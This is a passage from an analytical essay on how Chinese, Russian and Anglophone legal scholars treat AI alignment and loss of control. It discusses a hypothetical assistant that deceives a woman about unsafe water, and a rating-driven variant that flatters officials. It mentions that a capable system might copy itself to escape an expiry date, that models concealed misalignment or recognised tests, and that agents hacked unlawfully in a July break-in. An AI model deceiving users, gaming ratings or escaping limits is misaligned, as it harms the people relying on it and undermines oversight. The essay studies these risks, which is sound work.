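Chinese officials describe the values that AI should follow differently at home and abroad. The binding domestic rules include the 12 core socialist values, among them patriotism and harmony, but also democracy, equality and honesty. AI Safety in China reports that vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu, speaking at the UN Security Council in September 2025, called for AI that is aligned with the shared values of humanity and always under human control. Those shared values may overlap with the domestic ones, but they are not part of a binding rule.

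In *The Alignment of AI Ethics Governance and AI Rule of Law* (2026), Wang Shao of Tongji University's School of Marxism looks for values people could agree on. Wang borrows the British philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between maximalist and minimalist alignment. Maximalist alignment would give AI the best human values, across a whole society or even the world. Minimalist alignment would tie AI to human values just closely enough to avoid unsafe results. Wang prefers the minimalist kind because people disagree about what is best but can often agree on what they don't want, such as violence or pollution.

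Wang then takes "mainstream values" as the baseline, because several Chinese regulations tell companies to uphold them. This gives up much of the advantage of minimalism, since these values include patriotism, which goes beyond a minimal rule such as a ban on helping people make bombs. Wang admits that a minimal consensus can hide people's differing interests. But he suggests that people may misunderstand mainstream values when some momentary need goes unmet, which doesn't address those who understand an official value and reject it.

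Another possibility is to let users' own values guide their AI. Wang quotes a 2024 article in *China Legal Science* on "personalised" alignment, which argues that the state cannot simply unify the values of AI through law and public policy. Personalised alignment would suit a vegetarian who wants recipes, but it would also lead a fraudster's assistant to help with fraud. It therefore needs legal limits, and someone still has to decide how much of the official value system those limits should include.

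### The drunk man in the self-driving car

Wang proposes to reconcile AI ethics with AI law, and tests his approach on a puzzle. After dinner, a drunk man gets into his own self-driving car with a friend's help. He presses a few buttons and falls asleep in the driver's seat, and the police stop the car on the way to his home. It is unclear whether he was driving, and it would be even less clear if he had been asleep in the back seat and his sober friend had started the car.

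Wang wants law and ethics to work together from design to punishment. Designers would build the car to keep a drunk driver from starting it and to alert an emergency contact. A manufacturer that met national standards would not be negligent if an accident happened, but it would have to recall cars if it later discovered defects. Once the cars were on sale, the law would set firm limits and ethics would set a more flexible standard. A type of system that led to illegal drunk driving would have to leave the market until a new version passed an ethical test that included the law. Penalties would be proportionate, so a man who had no idea what was happening might face only moral criticism.

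This division of labour has some merit, because ethical guidelines alone give regulators no power to take a car off the road. But Wang also argues that when a journey violated the minimal ethics of safety, the authorities could treat those involved as drivers and apply criminal law to them, even if nobody counts as the driver under existing law. This would bring back conviction by analogy on ethical grounds. Wang himself mentions a weakness in his ethical test, which is that an AI system able to claim falsely that it has been aligned might also pass the test.

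### Alignment in both directions

In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (2026), Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, who work on ethics at Southeast University in Nanjing, fear that people are beginning to align themselves with AI. They call this *reverse value alignment*. People who phrase every question the way a chatbot handles best are already adapting to it. In their account, AI first only appears to share human values, then people let it shape their judgment, and finally society gives priority to whatever resembles machine thinking. Like gradual disempowerment, this process does not require machines to rebel.

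Sun and Wang propose treating humans and AI as two subjects whose intentions have to agree. Researchers would test whether those intentions still agree when humans and AI cooperate and when they come into conflict. AI would get robot bodies so that it could learn about values from experience and not only from text and scores. The law would include AI in the chain of responsibility and could supervise or even punish it, which raises the problems of machine guilt again.

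They also want to limit every system's lifespan, abilities, resources and social influence. For example, a "decay function" could gradually reduce a system's performance. A system that lost 10% of its remaining computing allowance each month would have less than half left after seven months.

These limits fit badly with the idea of two equal subjects, since nobody would give an equal an expiry date. Sun and Wang reply that the equality exists only at the level of ideas, but then it is hard to see what the equality adds. The limits themselves are more useful. A cap on computing power restricts what a system can do whatever its goals are, and outsiders can check whether it is being followed. An expiry date is riskier, because a capable system with long-term goals would have a reason to copy itself or remove the date. An expiry date also does not prevent harm before that date.

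### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, defines loss of control more narrowly than Li does, as the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists possible sources of this risk, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. Misalignment is therefore a possible cause of loss of control in the code, whereas Li's definition counts it as loss of control. The European list does not include self-awareness.

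The code is also clearer about who has to act. Developers who sign it must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if the remaining risk is within that limit. The underlying duties in the AI Act also bind developers who don't sign. Framework 2.0 contains similar safeguards, but no binding duty backs them. The European code also leaves open whose intent and whose values count.

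### A model that obeys the state and deceives its users

A hypothetical assistant follows every official instruction, and officials can inspect it, retrain it and switch it off. After a chemical leak, a woman asks it whether her town's water is safe. The assistant has data showing that it is unsafe, but officials have ordered it to reassure people, so it tells her she can drink the water.

Nobody has lost control of this assistant under Li's definition, because it does what the officials intended and they can intervene. The same is true under the European definition, although the code lists harmful manipulation of large numbers of people as a separate risk. Neither the Chinese nor the English term for loss of control covers what is wrong here. "Secure and controllable" is little more help to the woman. Under the 2021 norms she may stop using the assistant whenever she likes, but she doesn't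 know she has a reason to.

Whether the assistant is aligned depends on whose values count. Honesty is a core socialist value and the 2023 rules forbid false and harmful information, so the assistant falls short of the published rules. But if alignment means doing what officials currently want, it is perfectly aligned. Anglophone writers face the same ambiguity, since they could call the assistant aligned if they judge it by its developer's intentions, but not if they judge it by its users' intentions.

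The case is different if nobody ordered the lie and the assistant, which still obeys every official command, has learned that reassuring answers earn better ratings. Residents who believe it stop reporting symptoms, and it may also tell officials what they want to hear. Officials could still shut it down, but they might never learn that they should. A Chinese regulator and an alignment researcher would then both want to find this fault, but a test that mainly checks for forbidden content would probably miss it.

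## Who reads whom, and why the literatures stay apart

The Chinese term for value alignment is a literal translation from English, so the idea has passed into at least one other language. Yet most lawyers who write about AI in Russia, China, Germany and France argue about fault, guilt and custody without mentioning experiments on what AI models have learned to pursue. Article counts, surveys and reference lists show roughly how wide the gap is between their work and alignment writing, and give a few clues to its causes.

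### Counting articles

National borders explain less of the gap than one might expect. *AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts English-language articles on the subject by the country where their authors work. From 2019 to 2024, 11,829 articles (21% of the total) had an author at an American organisation, 6,772 (12%) had one at a Chinese organisation and 2,588 (5%) had one at a German organisation. China's output grew by 365% over the period and America's by 66%.

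The American lead is larger among the most-cited tenth of articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates the American share of these at 44%, compared with 18% for China and 17% for Europe, but calls the figures fuzzy. It also notes that Chinese researchers are less prominent in safety than in AI research as a whole.

These counts leave out articles without an English title or abstract. They also use a definition of AI safety that goes beyond existential risk, as Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* explains. An article about biased hiring software might count, so the totals don't measure how many researchers study misaligned goals. But thousands of articles on AI safety have Chinese or German authors, so law and safety research are also separated within those countries' universities.

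According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), concern about extreme risks in China grew first in the elite technical community, then gained some traction in top policy circles. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from technical and policy leaders in both countries. Neither study surveyed law professors.

Chinese legal scholars had taken up AI in large numbers well before then. *Current Status and Research Hotspots of Core Journals of Law*, a study of 13,700 articles in leading Chinese law journals from 2016 to 2021, lists AI among the main topics, alongside the new Civil Code and judicial reform. Zhu Dongyun and Chu Jianxun (2024), in *Research Frontiers and Trends of Artificial Intelligence Research in China*, analysed articles on AI from 2017 to 2023 in China's main citation index for the social sciences. They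 found that research took off in 2017 and grew sharply in 2018, mainly in philosophy, management, education and law. Their list of expected future topics includes the digital economy, ethical dilemmas, the labour market and the status of intelligent machines, which is the subject of the robot-guilt debate, but it does not include alignment.

### What law professors think about the far future

In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter describe their survey of more than 500 legal academics at leading universities, all in the English-speaking world. The academics rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how much their country's law protects various groups, and how much it should. They thought the law should protect people in the far future roughly two and a half to three times as much as they believed it does now.

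Most of them (74.5%) also agreed that law can predictably and feasibly influence the world at least 100 years from now. Fewer (40.9%) agreed when the period was 1,000 years, but they still outnumbered those who disagreed. Answers were similar when the questions named particular risks, including AI.

Law professors in the four countries might answer differently, although Martínez and Winter found broad agreement across types of legal training. More importantly, someone can want the law to protect future generations without believing that an AI system might escape human control. Martínez and Winter also cite a finding that about a third of the world's constitutions mention future generations, 62% of them in connection with the environment. The German and French constitutions both make that connection, so a lawyer in either country could care a great deal about the far future and still think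 first of the climate.

### Five reference lists

Reference lists show more directly who reads whom. The table covers five complete lists, three from Russian or Chinese criminal lawyers and two from Anglophone writers on law and the future of AI. The longest is in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), in which 17 authors survey a new field that uses law to guide how AI systems behave.

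Besides Bostrom, Hallevy and Asimov, the table tracks mentions of Stuart Russell and Ugo Pagallo. Russell is a US-based computer scientist whose 2019 book *Human Compatible* is a standard work on alignment. Pagallo is an Italian legal philosopher who writes in English about robots.

| Article | Bostrom | Russell | Technical alignment papers | Hallevy | Pagallo | Asimov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
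| Liu Yanhong (2019) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Verfassungsblog (2022) | As editor | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lopashenko and co-authors (2023) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | In the text |
| Mosechkin (2025) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kolt and colleagues (2026) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Five articles are too few to represent thousands, and these were not chosen at random and include none that is German or French. They also differ in age, and Liu Yanhong wrote before researchers had run experiments that a newer article could cite. Still, the table shows that whether an article cites Bostrom is a poor test of its interest in alignment. The Russian article from Saratov cites him, but the Anglophone survey of legal alignment does not, despite having hundreds of references.

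The lists differ more clearly in the technical papers they include. Kolt and his colleagues cite experiments in which models concealed their misalignment or recognised that they were being tested. None of the three Russian and Chinese lists includes such work. Mosechkin cites technical research, but it concerns the attacks on AI that he wants to criminalise, such as printed patches that confuse face recognition.

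### How the Saratov scholars use Bostrom

Lopashenko, Kobzeva and Rozhavsky cite Bostrom's forecast of superintelligence, which has human-level AI arriving around the middle of this century. They also report warnings from Elon Musk and others in the industry. Some experts suspected that these warnings were a competitive trick. The three scholars think that may be true, but that ignoring the warnings would be rash.

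They are more worried that criminal law has fallen behind, which they attribute more to the harm AI is already causing than to what a superintelligence might do in the future. Their evidence includes a report that military drones autonomously attacked fighters in Libya in 2020, and 392 crashes in a single year involving cars with automated driving functions, six of them fatal.

This is a decision about priorities, since they never argue that Bostrom is wrong. They take from him only the forecast of an intelligence explosion, which they use to raise alarm at the start of the article, and leave out his reasons for expecting a superintelligence to have bad goals. Their legal argument makes little use of him. Their proposed ban on self-modifying AI would address part of his concern, but they cite two Russian criminal lawyers for the underlying principle.

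### Ideas change as they travel

Hallevy is known for arguing that AI systems could be criminally liable, but some scholars who use his work reject that conclusion. In a 2015 book, he listed five attributes of an intelligent entity: communication, knowledge of itself, knowledge of the outside world, goal-driven behaviour and creativity. Liu Yanhong uses the list to show how little of what her colleagues call AI deserves the name, and then rejects criminal liability for machines altogether. The Saratov scholars describe his models of liability and reject the one that makes the AI itself directly liable.

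Chinese lawyers have long drawn on German scholarship to answer questions they were already asking. Liu Yanhong cites a Chinese translation of the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin's textbook for the principle that criminal law is a last resort, and uses it to argue against colleagues who would punish robots. The dispute between Hilgendorf and Joerden over free will reached Chinese readers through a law journal, and Beck's "risk society" became the basis of a Chinese theory of criminal law.

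English can also connect two countries where it is a foreign language. The reference list of Mosechkin, a Russian criminal lawyer, includes Mamak's article on AGI crimes, so he has come across existential risk through a Polish criminal lawyer writing in English. Such routes favour ideas that somebody has already put in legal terms, because a criminal lawyer can use the possible offence in Mamak's article more readily than an experiment on a model's hidden goals, which gives him nothing he can immediately put into a criminal code.

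### Legal alignment

Some Anglophone scholars have also begun to connect the two fields through *legal alignment*, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. This differs from regulation, which imposes requirements on developers. Kolt and his colleagues want both, and describe legal alignment as a minimum standard for good behaviour, since much harmful conduct is legal.

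They propose that an AI system could follow the legal rules that would bind a human in its place, so that an agent building a website would not copy copyrighted pictures. It could also interpret vague instructions as lawyers do, so an agent told to "respect privacy" might look at earlier cases and at the purpose of the instruction. Developers could also copy legal relationships, for instance by making an assistant act only within the authority its user has given it, as an employee must.

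Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, says that earlier writers treated law as an umpire that penalises badly aligned systems. He would also use it as a coach that guides how systems are aligned. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for what turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500 car race. A room there costs $1,000, and an equally good one in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. The assistant has to stay within its authority, put the user's interests before a commission for OpenAI, and work out whether the user wants to attend the race. It also must not blackmail the hotelier for a discount, even if the user wouldn't mind. Boeglin points out that contract, agency and criminal law already contain detailed answers to problems like these.

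The requirement that an AI system obey rules "as if" it were human avoids much of the Russian and Chinese debate about guilt. A developer can train a model not to do what would be theft if a person did it, without deciding whether the model has a will. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses similar wording for conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

However, a clear rule is only useful if the system follows it. Kolt and his colleagues write that a legally aligned coding agent would not hack unlawfully, but recognising that an attack was wrong did not stop most of the agents in July. Law can help specify better what a model should do, though developers still have to find a training method that makes it comply. The survey concedes that legal alignment does not solve every problem, and warns that developers who train for good scores on legal tests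 may produce systems that break the law in ways that are hard to detect.

The survey's legal sources are overwhelmingly Anglophone, and every reference is in English. It cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas in translation and Teubner as co-author of an English article on AI as a legal person. It also discusses the EU's AI Act and treats the choice of jurisdiction as a serious design problem. But its methods of interpretation include originalism, a mainly American theory that a text keeps the meaning it had when adopted. According to its glossary, precedent requires courts to decide similar cases the same way, which is not generally true in France or Germany.

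This limits what a legally aligned system could do abroad. An agent interpreting a German contract would need the methods German judges use, and American canons of interpretation might lead it to the wrong answer. The paper also omits some useful earlier work. It discusses a duty of loyalty for AI systems, citing English-language work from 2020 and 2023, but not the similar duty that Demiaux and Si Abdallah proposed in 2017.

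The argument from legitimacy is even harder to apply in other legal systems. Kolt and his colleagues prefer law to company policies because, in democracies, the public has some influence over how law is made. They accept that a well-aligned system must disobey laws that support genocide or slavery, and suggest human rights as a possible guide when domestic law violates them. A developer in Russia or China may not be free to put human rights ahead of domestic law, since the law there requires certain models or services to comply with officially defined values.

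### Explaining the gap

Language explains why Anglophone writers neglect foreign doctrine better than it explains why foreign lawyers neglect Anglophone writing. Six of the 20 works the Saratov scholars cite are in English, and 17 of Mosechkin's 41 are in languages other than Russian, so these lawyers can evidently find foreign work when it interests them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has also appeared in all four languages, so their readers don't need English to learn the basic argument. Machine translation now makes it easy to get a rough reading of almost any article, which weakens the excuse on both sides.

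Legal scholars' habit of working from existing codes explains the separation better, but not completely. It accounts for Mosechkin's search for gaps in the criminal code and for Liu Yanhong's view that AI changes how old concepts apply without challenging the concepts themselves. But most American legal writing on AI also concerns regulation and liability, and Kolt and his colleagues complain that alignment research has generally overlooked law. If codes were the main cause, common-law scholars should have closed the gap by now. Legal training everywhere teaches lawyers to ask who is legally responsible for a harm, but seldom covers how developers train a model.

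Careers and money probably reinforce this separation. Liu Yanhong accuses colleagues of chasing citations and journal space with fashionable topics. In her own article, she acknowledges a major state grant for research on big data and the courts. Kolt and his colleagues acknowledge the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, two American funders known for supporting work on AI risk. Grants affect which questions scholars have time to study, though they don't make either argument wrong. Legal alignment is also still a small field. Boeglin co-wrote Kolt's survey, which has 17 authors, and in his own article he thanks Kolt, Caputo and Winter, who co-wrote the survey of law professors.

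State policy may explain the Chinese surge. Liu Yanhong dates the explosion in criminal-law research on AI to 2017 and says it was "perhaps" due to the national AI development plan issued that year. The plan called for research on civil and criminal liability, and many lawyers then produced it. Zhu and Chu's dates are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. AlphaGo beat the world's top Go player in China in May 2017, two months before the plan, and the robot Sophia became a Saudi citizen that October.

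Policy can also discourage attention to extreme risks. The Saratov scholars note that Russia is not among the leaders in digital technology, and warn that legal limits out of proportion to existing risks could drive IT specialists away from the Russian market. The concern is reasonable for a country trying to catch up, and it makes present harms a more attractive subject than a superintelligence that would probably be built elsewhere.

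The remaining possibility is that lawyers know the alignment argument and reject it. Ye Liangfang argued that strong AI is impossible, and Liu Yanhong compares legislating for it to writing laws for aliens, but both were attacking the idea of a machine with a will of its own, which the alignment argument doesn't depend on. Silence is even weaker evidence of disagreement, because a scholar may not cite alignment papers either because they haven't read any or because they found them unconvincing.

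### How to find out

A survey of legal academics in the four countries could show whether they are unaware of the alignment argument or disagree with it. Respondents would say whether they knew the argument and then whether they accepted each step, from misaligned goals to resistance to correction and lasting loss of control. Half of them could first read a short account, in their own language, of the July break-in and the main experiments. If that half then took the danger more seriously than the other half, lack of information would be part of the explanation. If their views of the danger changed but their legal proposals did not, professional habit would be the more likely cause.

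Researchers could use publication dates to test whether official signals drive Chinese legal research. If they do, the number of articles on loss of control should have grown since Framework 2.0 appeared in September 2025, and faster than in countries without such a document. To rule out general excitement about AI as the cause, researchers would also have to compare this growth with that of articles on AI topics the framework doesn't mention.

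The July break-in is a rough natural experiment, because lawyers everywhere learned of it at about the same time. Zhdanov and Volevodz kept to familiar legal categories in their comments to the press that autumn, but law journals take longer. The journals' 2027 issues will show whether lawyers who discuss the break-in cite METR's investigation of what the agents were trying to achieve, or only articles of their own legal codes.
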